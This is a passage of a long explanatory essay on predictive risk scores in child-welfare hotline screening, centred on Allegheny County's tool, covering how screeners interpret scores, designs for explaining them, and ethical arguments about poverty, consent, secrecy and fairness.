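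So a colour that implies a recommendation seems to have some effect at the top of the scale and hardly any elsewhere. Allegheny goes further by requiring a supervisor to approve any decision to close a high-scoring referral. Haim and Vaithianathan found that teams opened the tool more often over time, even as its effect on their decisions faded. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring referrals by default and ask teams to give reasons for exceptions, much as Allegheny does.

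No study has isolated the effect of Allegheny's default. That would require comparing referrals that scored just below 18 with those just above it, or showing screeners the same score with and without the default. Rittenhouse and colleagues infer its importance from where the changes happened, but their groups don't match the rule exactly because they used third-version scores for years when screeners saw an earlier version. The Colorado trial in *Better Together* suggests that a score can narrow a racial gap without a default. Teams there had none, and the gap narrowed among low-scoring children rather than high-scoring ones.

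### Tools that agencies use after screening

Some agencies use risk models only after opening an investigation, and the evidence on these models is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise two studies of them. Eiermann (2024) used data from 121 US counties and found no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions for children from low-income families may have increased. Parker and colleagues (2022) found more investigations of poorer families in some counties of a state and smaller disparities in others. A model used at this stage can't change which families the hotline sends for investigation, so these results are only weak evidence about the AFST. They do suggest that a tool can narrow the gap between Black and white families while widening the gap between poor and better-off families. The Allegheny studies have examined the income gap only through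 neighbourhood poverty.

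## How call screeners read and use the scores

Most of the screeners who used the AFST every day knew little about how it worked. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, almost five years after the county launched the tool. The workers remembered a short lesson on how to run it and view the result, but few recalled being told which records it used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The screen showed a number or a protocol label, with no reasons.

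The county publishes detailed documentation of the model for outsiders, but it deliberately told its own staff very little. The tool's designers and managers feared that screeners who knew the inputs would alter their entries to get the score they wanted.

More training helped only a little in Colorado. Douglas County required its teams to attend a three-hour session, which covered the records used to calculate the score and explained that the score was not based on the current call and did not dictate a decision. Eiermann and colleagues found that one person in the room could usually explain what a score meant, but others had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used.

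Workers who misunderstand a score could follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. The studies of both counties found that workers often ignored the scores and showed little blind trust in them. The studies also suggest that a rule or a watchful manager can change workers' decisions without improving anyone's understanding of the score.

### Guessing at the logic

Screeners in Allegheny County taught themselves how the tool scored families. They read a family's history, bet informally on the score, then ran the tool to see who was right. Some calculated a score with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records affected it. When a score looked odd, they discussed it with colleagues, although the official procedure involves only one screener and one supervisor.

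They ended up with a rough theory of the model. Kawakami and colleagues compared it with the county's published documentation.

| What workers thought raised the score | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|
| Many earlier referrals | Correct |
| A long record with public services and the courts | Partly correct: juvenile probation and substance abuse records raise it, some mental health diagnoses lower it slightly, and the model stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
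| More people on the referral | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but each additional child lowers it |
| A younger alleged victim | Largely correct |

Workers may have been more accurate about family size than the table suggests. An extra child has a negative weight but also gives the household another chance of a high score, since only the highest score counts. Adding an adult can have a much larger effect. One screener described a mother with no history at the agency whose referral became an automatic screen-in when staff added the father, because he had children with other women who had long histories there.

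Other guesses about the score were wrong. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect on the score, then reran an old case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse and saw the score rise. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs with no visible change in the inputs. Because the tool did not list the reasons for a score, she could not tell whether someone had updated a record or the tool had failed. Experiences like this led some workers to distrust the tool altogether.

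Workers in Douglas County could see parents' court records and often assumed that the model used them too. In fact, it used only child protection and public benefits records. So when a team dismissed a high score by attributing it to a parent's arrests, that explanation could not be correct.

### When a score changes a decision

Interviews rely on workers' accounts of their own habits, which can be unreliable. One Allegheny screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. The same screener then switched from "screen out" to "screen in" while a researcher watched, after seeing a high score that did not trigger the mandatory rule.

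Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County. The county recorded 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. The transcripts cover 207 referrals, which teams discussed for an average of 12 minutes each. Teams spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the caller's report and three on a first discussion. Teams with access to the score then opened it. The workers knew that researchers would study the recordings. The county had also only recently introduced the tool, so workers' habits may have changed since.

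If the score matched the team's view, the workers said so and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. But a score can match by accident, for example if the model and the team rely on the same misleading record.

Teams had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One team that could not decide about a complex referral opened the score, saw an 8 and found that it didn't help. A worker on another case called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". But children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, compared with 35 percent for those who scored 20, so an 8 meant a low risk, not an even chance. The screen displayed these probabilities next to the score, but nobody discussed them in the transcripts. Displaying the probability is therefore not enough to correct the misreading. Allegheny's workers also had trouble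 with scores from 10 to 14, which they called "yellow reports".

Disagreement produced the longest conversations. In one, a worker guessed that the score would be 8, learned that it was 15, asked whether the family had much history, heard "not too bad" and stayed with 8. Workers usually explained such gaps by the model's limits:

- They thought that it gave too much weight to the past. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.
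- They thought that it overreacted to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, whatever the circumstances.
- They thought that it missed the context. Another team closed a neglect referral that scored 19 because the child did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had got home from school in the end.

Many of these objections are sound. The model did not use information from the current call, and a caller's account can outweigh years of records. But the model lacked that information on every referral, so a team that sets aside one score for this reason could set aside all of them. To learn anything from the score, the team would have to ask whether this call contains something that makes the family safer than its history suggests.

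Only two decisions clearly changed, both from closing a referral to looking further. In a physical abuse case with a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In a sexual abuse case with a score of 20, the team had planned to close the referral because the child already had another one open. Instead, the team contacted the colleagues handling the other referral and proposed a single investigation. Teams had the score for only some of the 207 referrals, so the share of decisions that changed among those was higher than two in 207.

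The researchers also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a ten-point higher score lowering the odds of an investigation by about 60 percent or raising them by about 80 percent.

Allegheny's screeners discounted scores for similar reasons, often using information that was not available to the model. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score even though the child faces no new danger. A teenager whose only problem is truancy may get a high score because of old records. In one case, staff closed a high-scoring referral in which the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they opened an investigation despite a low score because the caller was worried about a visiting relative whom the model had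 not counted. These checks help explain how screeners caught many of the wrong scores in the tool's first year and how their overrides could narrow racial gaps.

Some workers gave the score weight when they were unsure or in a hurry. One screener found it useful for reports of a dirty house, where she worried that her own values were affecting her judgment. This is close to what the county intended. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the score was meant to help staff when the caller's information is incomplete or inconclusive.

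Others followed the score because they thought managers expected it. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Workers did not know whether there was an acceptable number of overrides, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. Some admitted to screening in families against their own judgment. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that screeners always keep their discretion over the score, but workers can still feel that using it will count against them.

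Investigators complained to supervisors about cases that looked trivial, and the supervisors found those cases hard to defend because investigators could not see the score. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators the work.

Such pressure may be one reason Allegheny's decisions on high-scoring families changed while Douglas County's barely did. But a score can also change decisions elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw the score during investigations. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others and reduced later referrals.

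### Five ways to explain a score

Workers in Allegheny and Colorado asked for the reasons behind the scores. Researchers at MIT worked for about a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, to build displays that show those reasons. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the project. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, also helped build the county's risk model, a LASSO with 461 inputs.

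Zytek and colleagues first watched the county's screeners decide referrals without a score. They then set up a simulated meeting in which three teams each decided seven to nine real past referrals, using the usual case information and a score. The researchers identified four problems. The teams did not trust the score when it contradicted them, had no method for resolving a disagreement, were unsure what a prediction of removal meant for their decision, and worried that a number would discourage critical thinking.

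The researchers then designed five displays:

- The first listed the inputs that had raised or lowered this child's score, with a bar for the size of each effect.
- A "sandbox" let the worker change up to four inputs and see the new score.
- Another showed what had happened to past children with similar records.
- A general page ranked the inputs by their importance to the model as a whole.
- The last showed how often children with a given score had left home, and what their records looked like.

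Screeners objected to the display of similar children because their training discourages them from deciding one case by its resemblance to another. The researchers left that display out of the formal test.

Twelve data and social scientists tried the other four displays first, and then 13 of the county's screeners did. Each person read real callers' accounts with the names changed, saw a score and the displays, and decided whether to investigate. To protect privacy, the researchers paired the accounts with artificial family records. After each case, they asked which displays had helped.

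| Display | Helpful to screeners (73 case reviews) | Helpful to non-experts (75 case reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past children with this score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Importance of inputs overall | 0% | 0% |

Lack of time probably explains part of this clear preference. Larimer's teams spend five to ten minutes on a referral, including only one or two on the final discussion, which leaves no time to explore a model.

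The study does not show that the list of reasons improved decisions. Every participant had the displays, so no group had the score alone, and the artificial records had no real outcomes to check decisions against. The screeners also worked individually, whereas the county decides in teams. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) similarly criticises research on people and AI because most of it takes place in labs or on crowdsourcing sites, where nobody faces the time limits, scarce resources and organisational pressure of a real agency.

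### How a fact can lower a score

One screener saw a large blue bar, which indicates lower risk, next to a statement that both parents' dates of birth were missing, and could not see how missing dates protected a child. Other screeners might be puzzled to see two recent referrals listed as a "protective factor", but neither bar is necessarily an error.

The displays used a method called SHAP, which divides the difference between one child's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the simplest form of the calculation is:

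contribution = weight × (this child's value − the average child's value)

In the earlier example, the inputs for the five-year-old from the family with the unpaid gas bill added up to −1.65, a 16 percent chance of removal. The weights below are from that example, and both they and the averages for referred children are invented. For yes-or-no inputs, 1 means yes, and the average is the share of children with a yes.

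| Input | Weight | This child | Average referred child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals in the past year | +0.35 | 2 | 3 | −0.35 |
| Parent in county jail in the past year | +0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.48 |
| Medicaid paid for the birth | +0.25 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Child aged 9 to 12 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

The average child's total is −1.98. The four contributions add up to +0.33, which brings it to −1.65, the five-year-old's total.

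The weight on referrals is positive, so every referral raises the predicted risk. The bar is still blue because this child has had two referrals, fewer than the average referred child. Compared with having no referrals, those two raise the predicted chance of removal from 9 to 16 percent. Both comparisons are correct, but a screener who sees only the blue bar may conclude that the agency's past contact with the family is reassuring.

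The last row can mislead for a different reason. The five-year-old's risk goes up because the child is not aged 9 to 12. An early version of Sibyl displayed such inputs as "false", which confused people, so the researchers replaced these labels with plain statements about the child. The model also used age both as a number and as a set of age groups, so one age input could have a large effect while another had none. The researchers added these contributions together and showed a single line for age.

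The missing birth dates need another explanation, which the study does not give. Agencies may lack these dates mostly for parents they have had little contact with, and those parents' children may enter foster care less often. The input would then predict removal well enough, but it would describe the agency's records rather than the parents.

Zytek and colleagues conclude that recognisable inputs may matter more to screeners than a simple formula. The screeners struggled with a LASSO, even though its formula is simple enough for a person to write down.

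### Should screeners see the reasons?

Showing screeners the reasons for a score could help them catch errors. During the AFST's first-year glitch, any screener who had just read a file with several earlier referrals would have noticed the reason "no earlier referrals" next to the score. The Allegheny supervisor would also have seen which input had moved a score from 14 to 7.

Call screeners may not use the reasons given for a score to correct the model's logic. Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners tried to do this, and found that they tended to disregard scores they thought were wrong. This protects the family in that case, but the fault remains in the model and can affect later families.

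Giving reasons for a score also makes it easier to hold people to account. A supervisor who overrides the high-risk protocol must justify the decision in writing, and a score without reasons is hard to argue against. One supervisor told the same research team that knowing which facts had driven a score would help to justify disagreeing with it. Several workers wanted an explanation they could show to the people affected by their decisions, including the investigators.

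Showing screeners the reasons for a score may give them false confidence in it. *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a companion study of the same office, cites experiments in which explanations led people to rely on an algorithm even when it was badly wrong. The Sibyl study found hints of the same problem. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it matched their intuition. Five answers mentioned the number of factors on the list, which is very weak evidence that a score is right. The non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of their reviews, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. A newly hired screener might behave more like the non-experts.

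Listing reasons can also lead people to count the same fact twice. Suppose a child has a 10 percent chance of later being removed from home, and four recent referrals raise it to 20 percent. The screener and the model both arrive at 20 percent from the same referrals. If the screener then treats the score as new evidence and raises the odds by the same factor again, the estimate becomes 36 percent. A list can make this worse by repeating a fact in several forms, as the AFST does with a parent's months in jail. It can also prevent the mistake by making clear that the score is high because of the referrals the screener has just read about. In the Douglas County transcripts, workers mostly made the opposite error, dismissing a high score because they recognised the history behind it.

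The county worried that screeners would adjust their entries, and there is some evidence for this concern. In a study that Kawakami and colleagues cite, caseworkers elsewhere changed their answers on an assessment form because they saw no other way to regain control over their decisions. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) points out that even honest workers fill in forms differently from one another. But the AFST takes most of its inputs automatically from records, so a screener can mainly influence the type of allegation and the list of people on the referral.

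Workers could still try to influence scores even though the model's details were kept secret. One Allegheny worker, who believed that the allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if doing so might raise it unfairly. Others learned how each relative affected the score by running the tool twice. The county could address the problem more directly by saving every run and showing supervisors any entry that changed after the first score appeared.

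On this evidence, it is probably worth showing screeners a short list of reasons for each score, mainly because workers who weren't given reasons made guesses that were partly wrong. But none of these studies compared screeners who saw reasons with screeners who saw the same scores without them. A study that makes this comparison should include some deliberately faulty scores, since an explanation that makes people more comfortable with correct scores may also make them more comfortable with wrong ones.

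### Designing a score for a team

In the companion study, Kawakami and colleagues showed ideas for changing the AFST's display to 12 of Allegheny's screeners and supervisors, though not everyone saw every idea.

| Proposed addition | Workers who thought that it would help |
|---|---|
| Control over which facts and people the score counts | 8 of 8 |
| Facts that the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 |
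| Facts that the model used, beside facts that it could not use | 6 of 8 |
| Outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Feedback on the worker's own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

Workers reacted to sketches rather than working software, so these numbers are weak evidence about what they would use. Larimer's screeners had also asked for a way to explore "what if" questions, but found the sandbox helpful in only a sixth of their reviews.

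Allegheny's workers wanted to be able to remove a dead relative, or a father who no longer sees the child, from the calculation. This would fix a real weakness, but it would also let a worker remove anyone whose data made the score conflict with the decision the worker preferred. The workers recognized this risk and suggested that the supervisor see both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for the change.

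Showing teams which facts the model could not use would help with the most common argument in Douglas County. If the screen showed that the score did not include the current call or the parents' court records, a team could stop guessing about this and discuss whether those facts changed its view of the case. The screen could also flag missing records. One Allegheny screener remembered a child with serious mental health problems whose score was low because the services had been in another county. Workers found this kind of warning more useful than a curve showing the score's statistical uncertainty, which several expected to ignore.

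Larimer's screeners found the display of reasons for a child's score most useful when deciding a case. One participant complained that the list was too long, so the researchers now show the ten inputs with the largest effects, with an option to see the rest. The screeners thought the general pages would be better for training, and the sandbox for supervisors reviewing past decisions. They also asked to see the facts that raise the score beside those that lower it, because their teams already list a family's dangers and strengths this way.

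Training could focus on the middle of the scale, where workers in both counties had trouble. The larger Colorado county in *Better Together* taught its workers with examples, and they knew that the chance of removal does not rise evenly with the score. Teams could also build on their guessing games by having each worker write down a recommendation before the score appears. The agency could then see how often the score changes workers' minds, without relying on their memory.

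A team also needs somewhere to send its objections. Allegheny's tool has a comment box, but workers said the replies mostly explained why the score was right, and some stopped writing. Some also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on changing it. An agency could easily mistake the resulting fall in overrides for growing trust.

Eiermann and colleagues leave open how workers would respond to newer AI tools that can process the caller's description as well as the family's records. Such a tool would answer the complaint that the score leaves out the call. But workers now correct the score using information from the call that the model could not have. If the model also used the call, workers would need to see which parts of it had affected the score. Otherwise, they could no longer tell whether their objection was based on new information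 or on something already reflected in the score.

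## Ethical arguments about scoring families

A family may have a fair complaint about being scored even if the score predicts well and screeners use it sensibly. The parents of the two hungry siblings never agreed to let the county combine their jail and birth records, and nobody will tell them that a computer gave their children a 16 and a 12. The scores may partly reflect events from years ago, or the past of a relative who has since left. A defender of the tool would answer that a teacher has called, someone has to decide whether to send an investigator, and a screener without the score would read the same files less consistently.

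### The review that approved the tool

Before launching its risk model, Allegheny County asked two academics for an ethical review: Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, who teaches child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley. The county's Department of Human Services published their analysis with the county's reply in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Dare had already argued, in a 2013 report for New Zealand's government, that accurate models of this kind do well by the ethical standards for medical screening programmes, so the county could have anticipated his general view.

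Dare and Gambrill's main argument is that a risk model should be compared with the other ways of deciding. Every call to the hotline already ends in a decision, and screeners who decide unaided also make mistakes and have biases. A model's errors, or the racial disparities reflected in its data, are therefore not an objection to it until someone makes that comparison. Dare and Gambrill believed that models make fewer errors than checklists or even very good professionals, and that an agency can measure a model's error rates but can hardly measure those of a screener's hunches. They judged the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) ethically appropriate, subject to conditions, and saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

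The comparison is the right one to make, but the conclusion assumes that the tool is more accurate in daily use, and the evidence for that is mixed. The county's own evaluation later found a modest gain in accurate investigations, nearly all of it among white children. Accuracy also can't be the only consideration. Reading parents' therapy notes or listening to their phone calls would probably improve the predictions too, but few people would think a county was obliged to do either.

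The reviewers' conditions suggest that they knew this. The table sets the main ones beside the county's reply.

| Concern | What the reviewers asked for | What the county replied |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives' privacy | Rules on using information about people who are not the main concern of the call | No concern, since screeners could already see all the data |
| Wrongly flagged families | Room for professional judgment, and a response that is supportive and as unintrusive as possible | The score should never override a worker's judgment |
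| Stigma | Scores only for trained staff who need them, and training not to treat high-risk parents as proven abusers | Access for trained staff only, after three hours of training with sample cases |
| Help after the score | Effective services and well-trained staff | The immediate task is to pick the right children to investigate, and services follow from that |
| Monitoring | Continuing checks on the tool, the training and the services | Two outside evaluations, weekly reports and a review of the model within a year |
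| Resources | No cuts to child protection on the strength of the tool | No specific answer |

The county still withholds the score from investigators and courts, as it promised. It has kept its other promises less well, since screeners remembered little of their training and some felt pressure to follow the score against their own judgment.

In their review, Dare and Gambrill cited the developers' finding that screeners who had to order a visit before deciding were more inclined to close referrals about Black children, whereas without a visit they were more inclined to investigate Black children than white ones. They took this as a sign that visits correct for bias. But when the county launched the tool, it stopped requiring these visits for children aged four to six and encouraged staff to order them at their discretion instead.

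Dare and Gambrill's answer on race also depends on what an investigation is like. They accepted that a model trained on police stops is dangerous. If officers stop young Black men too often, the records make young Black men look risky, and the model sends officers to stop them again. Dare and Gambrill thought a hotline was different because a high score leads a professional to visit the home, find out whether the child is really at risk, and offer help.

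Some parents who have had such visits describe them as harmful. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom a child welfare agency had investigated and people who worked for one. One parent described investigators stripping a child and going through the kitchen cabinets. A mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and took her child. The AFST also counts referrals over the previous year and a half, so a call that came to nothing can still raise a family's score on the next one. This is close to the feedback loop that the reviewers feared in policing. Their distinction holds only if investigations usually help families, and the best evidence for that, the Colorado trial in *Better Together*, is indirect.

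### Whether the model measures poverty

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, made the best-known case against the AFST in her book *Automating Inequality*. The county called parts of the book inaccurate, and Eubanks (2018) answered in an open reply. Her main objection is that the county has more data on poor and working-class families, which leads to higher scores and more scrutiny for them. She calls this unjust and discriminatory. According to Scientific American, the county's data warehouse takes in records from jails, probation, county mental health services, the benefits office and the public schools. A family that pays for its own therapist or nanny leaves no such record. Erin Dalton, who then ran the county's data office, had told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor", but thought the data could still help protect children.

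Suppose two fathers have the same addiction and their children are in the same danger. One goes to a county clinic and the other, who is richer, goes to a private one. If a county treatment record adds 0.5 to a total of −1.65, the estimate for the county patient's child rises from 16 to 24 percent, while the estimate for the private patient's child stays at 16. The 24 percent may well be right, but the richer family's score is too low, and it is unfair that only one father gets a visit. Deleting the input would treat the fathers alike by hiding both addictions. Judging by the ACLU's tests, this would reduce accuracy very little.

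Poverty can also raise a score because agencies remove more poor children than rich ones, and in some of those cases staff may have mistaken hardship for neglect. Adding the missing records of richer families would not correct this.

Eubanks reads the county's reply to her book as an admission that a record of public services raises the score for 55 percent of families. If so, it doesn't raise the score for the other 45 percent, which is possible because a regression weighs each record alongside the others. The model is therefore not simply a measure of poverty, though using public services still raises the score for most families. She also objects that the county dismissed 30 percent of its highest-risk cases as baseless, and calls this an unacceptable error rate. But county staff made those dismissals, so the figure doesn't show whether the score or the staff got those cases wrong.

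In *Using algorithms in child welfare*, Child Welfare Monitor defends the models by pointing to the link between high scores and injuries treated in hospital, which it says the press has ignored. The link is a good answer to the claim that the scores measure only poverty. It is a weaker answer to Eubanks, since poverty may also cause some of the injuries.

The other reply is that screeners without a score are biased too. They could already see the same records, and Vaithianathan and colleagues found that they had often investigated the lowest-risk cases. This is an argument against returning to unaided judgment, but not against a third option, a model that leaves out the inputs most tied to poverty, which neither Eubanks nor the county discussed much in their exchange.

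### Facts about the past and about other people

Parents can no longer change many of the inputs. The ACLU describes families as "marked in perpetuity" by them, with no way to escape their pasts. An opinion piece in Youth Today warns that a score could haunt a child and the child's own children and grandchildren. In the workshops, one parent thought it made no sense to judge a person by "somebody else's history", and another asked why her neighbours' cases should count against her.

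Child Welfare Monitor replies that whether parents can control a factor does not affect its relevance to the child's risk. A baby whose mother is too ill to feed him is in the same danger whether or not the illness is her fault. Assessing risk also requires reasoning from groups. A screener who worries about a father because he once hit a child is relying on what other such fathers went on to do. If agencies had to ignore every fact of that kind, they could not use past cases to judge risk.

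I think the reply settles less than it seems to.

A fact about a family can help predict maltreatment, but that doesn't settle who should bear the harm when the prediction is wrong. Few parents would object if an old record led to an offer of help, but an uninvited visit that may end in court is a much heavier burden.

In the siblings' case, the teacher's account of hungry children justifies a visit whatever the family's history. Weak calls are harder to judge. If the teacher had said only that the nine-year-old looked tired, and the score was 18, the default would be to send an investigator almost entirely because of the family's past. But a clean record also protects people, since a low score makes "screen out" the default for some families with older children. A county that ignored all history would remove that protection.

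A time limit on old records would meet much of the objection. The AFST's "ever-in" inputs never expire, and the ACLU found in its test that they add almost no accuracy, so the county could stop using those old records.

One former foster youth, who now runs a private agency, told Stapleton and colleagues that six open cases mean the agency failed to help six times. Such a record can reflect either the family or the service it received, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Several participants wanted any model to include data on the worker, the services and how much help the family got.

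### What a parent may know and challenge

*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that neither parents in Pittsburgh nor their lawyers may see the score. Robin Frank, a family lawyer there, told the Associated Press that families should have all the information in their file. Courts hear these cases in private and seal the records, so the reporters couldn't identify a single family that the tool had flagged. Oregon also withheld the scores from its tool. Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a tool at the time, planned to share its scores, and a manager there, Thad Paul, called it "unethical not to share the score with families".

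The secrecy comes from an ethical argument by Dare and Gambrill, who wanted only trained staff to see scores, to protect families from stigma. Such a rule keeps a score from the parent as well as from a judge or a neighbour. But a county could show parents their own score after the screening decision and still keep it from the investigator. The remaining risk is that a parent's lawyer brings the score into court, where it might sway the judge, but that would be the parent's choice.

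To challenge a score, a parent needs to know that it exists, which facts raised it, and whom to ask for a correction. In the earlier example, a parent's jail record adds 0.60 to the five-year-old's total. If the record belongs to another man with the same name, the corrected total is −2.25 and the estimate falls from 16 to 9.5 percent. A lawyer with the inputs and the weights could calculate the corrected total on paper.

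Interpretability can help protect a parent's right to challenge a score, but this is a weaker argument for a simple formula than it seems. Even with a black-box model, the county could delete an incorrect record and run the model again, and the parent would learn just as much. Access to the inputs therefore matters more than simplicity for correcting factual mistakes. A simple model helps more when the parent accepts the facts but thinks one of them shouldn't count, because the parent can see how much weight the county has given it. Even the regression used in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) would need some simplifying for this purpose, since one month in jail can affect as many as seven inputs.

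The objections to a right to challenge a score are reasons against a challenge before the visit, but not against a correction afterwards. The main objection is that the score only helps to decide whether to investigate, while a parent who faces a removal has a lawyer and a judge. Warning parents beforehand could also endanger a child, and a hotline can't hold an appeal before each decision. A later correction would still be useful because an uncorrected record will be there for the next call.

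Defenders such as Dare and Gambrill also say that models are more transparent than people. This is correct for an auditor with thousands of decisions, but a parent who can't see the score doesn't benefit. A 2018 evaluation, quoted in MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, found that stakeholders "overwhelmingly applauded" the county's openness. That same year, Eubanks complained that the county had published the list of variables but refused her the weights, without which she couldn't tell whether a variable raised or lowered a score. The county now gives out the weights on request.

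### Scoring without consent

Dare and Gambrill thought that meaningful consent was difficult and perhaps impossible. Nobody chooses whether to have a birth record or a criminal record, and people who need a public service often can't refuse to hand over their data. They offered three reasons why the county could go ahead anyway:

- A call about a child gives some grounds to look further.
- Scoring only the families in calls means looking at fewer people's records.
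- The screener was already entitled to see the data.

The county relied on the last reason, which is the weakest. The reviewers themselves said that its strength depends on how far the tool provides what a diligent screener could have found. A diligent screener could find each fact but could not weigh more than a hundred of them against the records of thousands of earlier families. The estimate is therefore new information about the family, even if every fact behind it was already available. The county's argument that the same people see the result is stronger.

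The argument from the call does not justify scoring families before anyone has reported them. Dare and Gambrill wrote that if an agency scored every child at birth, there would be no independent reason to set aside the usual assumptions about consent. By 2019 the county was preparing Hello Baby, a programme that scores the families of newborns in order to offer services before any report. TalkPoverty (2019) reports that critics saw it as another way for government to police the poor. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped to design both the hotline tool and Hello Baby, replied that Hello Baby was universal and used slightly different data. Her reply answers the complaint about targeting but not the reviewers' point about consent. On their reasoning, a score at birth would need a further safeguard, such as a real chance for parents to refuse.

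Data that an agency collects for one purpose tends to be used for others. Veale's *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families project* (2019) has separate sections on using no more data than necessary and on "function creep", both within the county and beyond it. Parents in the workshops feared the same thing. One said that communities hide their struggles when asking for help might bring an investigation. If many people do this, a model that counts service use will keep some families away from services, though nobody has measured how often.

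Where individual consent is impractical, a community could consent or refuse as a whole. Some American cities have considered laws requiring elected representatives to approve any new surveillance technology, and Stapleton and colleagues suggest the same for risk models. *The problematic rise of predictive analytics in child welfare* discusses Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. A vote wouldn't protect families under investigation, who are an unpopular minority, but it would at least make somebody defend the tool in public.

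### Who answers for a bad decision

County officials say that the tool is advisory and that staff make the decisions, according to Marketplace's *Should an algorithm play a role in child welfare decisions*. Dalton, who directed the department by 2022, said the tool helps people who would otherwise make up to 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Eubanks replies that the system triggers an investigation automatically if it will go ahead unless a supervisor stops it. She is right about referrals under the high-risk protocol, but the county is right about most others, because staff see a score and no default applies.

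A worker in the workshops pointed out that if a child died after staff had disagreed with the tool, people would say staff had been warned. A screener is unlikely to be blamed for a needless investigation that followed a high score. Workers who are officially free to overrule the tool therefore have a reason unrelated to the child to go along with high scores. Removing that freedom isn't clearly an improvement. One participant asked whether letting workers overrule the tool just lets bias back in, but didn't want to hand the whole decision to a tool.

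One way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have chosen differently. County leaders chose removal as the outcome to predict, and they chose the threshold and the default, so they should answer for the resulting pattern of decisions. One mother put this more sharply, saying that people program the computers, so nobody can act surprised by the results. The developers should answer for the model's design and for errors that testing could have caught. The screener should answer for what only a screener can know, such as what the teacher said and whether the file lists the right father.

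A parent who doesn't know about the score can't hold anyone to account for it. Frank told Ho and Burke that she was still trying to work out how the tool had affected her clients, and that there was no way to prove it.

### What parents and workers think is fair

For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues interviewed eight social workers or social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each. Participants looked at artificial cases modelled on Allegheny's data and said whether a fair algorithm should meet each of three standards: ignoring a characteristic, flagging equal shares of each group, or making equal errors about each group. They considered five characteristics, including family race and the use of public assistance.

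| Standard | Support across all five characteristics | Support for family race |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | 66.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Equal shares flagged (statistical parity) | 43.3% | 6 of 12 |
| Ignoring the characteristic | 41.7% | 6 of 12 |

The study interviewed only 12 people, and on the question of race, equal error rates led by two. The participants also understood the questions differently. Some took "should a fair algorithm do this?" to ask whether meeting the standard was enough for fairness, others whether it was necessary, and others whether someone should force the algorithm to meet it. Many who liked equal error rates didn't want to achieve them by making the model less accurate for one group, though this is often necessary. The researchers also didn't offer calibration, the standard that conflicts with equal error rates, as an option, so a county can't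 learn from the interviews which of the two standards people would give up.

Participants disagreed about whether an algorithm should know a family's race. One thought it needed this information to correct for bias, and another thought the information would introduce bias. A social worker argued that equalizing error rates could hide where a model does badly, and wanted to see the differences instead.

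Cheng and colleagues also showed participants 14 pairs of cases and asked which child should come first. Participants were unanimous on one pair, where one allegation was more serious than the other. Most gave equal priority to two cases that differed only by race. When the cases differed only in the child's age, six put the younger child first and five gave both equal priority. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't interview the people with the most at stake: parents who had been through Allegheny's child welfare system, and children.

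Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families in the child welfare system, agency staff and service providers, for *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019). The workshops took place in the United States in 2018, according to Toi Āria. The researchers found that general distrust of the existing system contributed a good deal to people's discomfort with algorithms, and they recommend more transparency and better communication. People at community workshops described in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) also complained that the tools judge families by their deficits.

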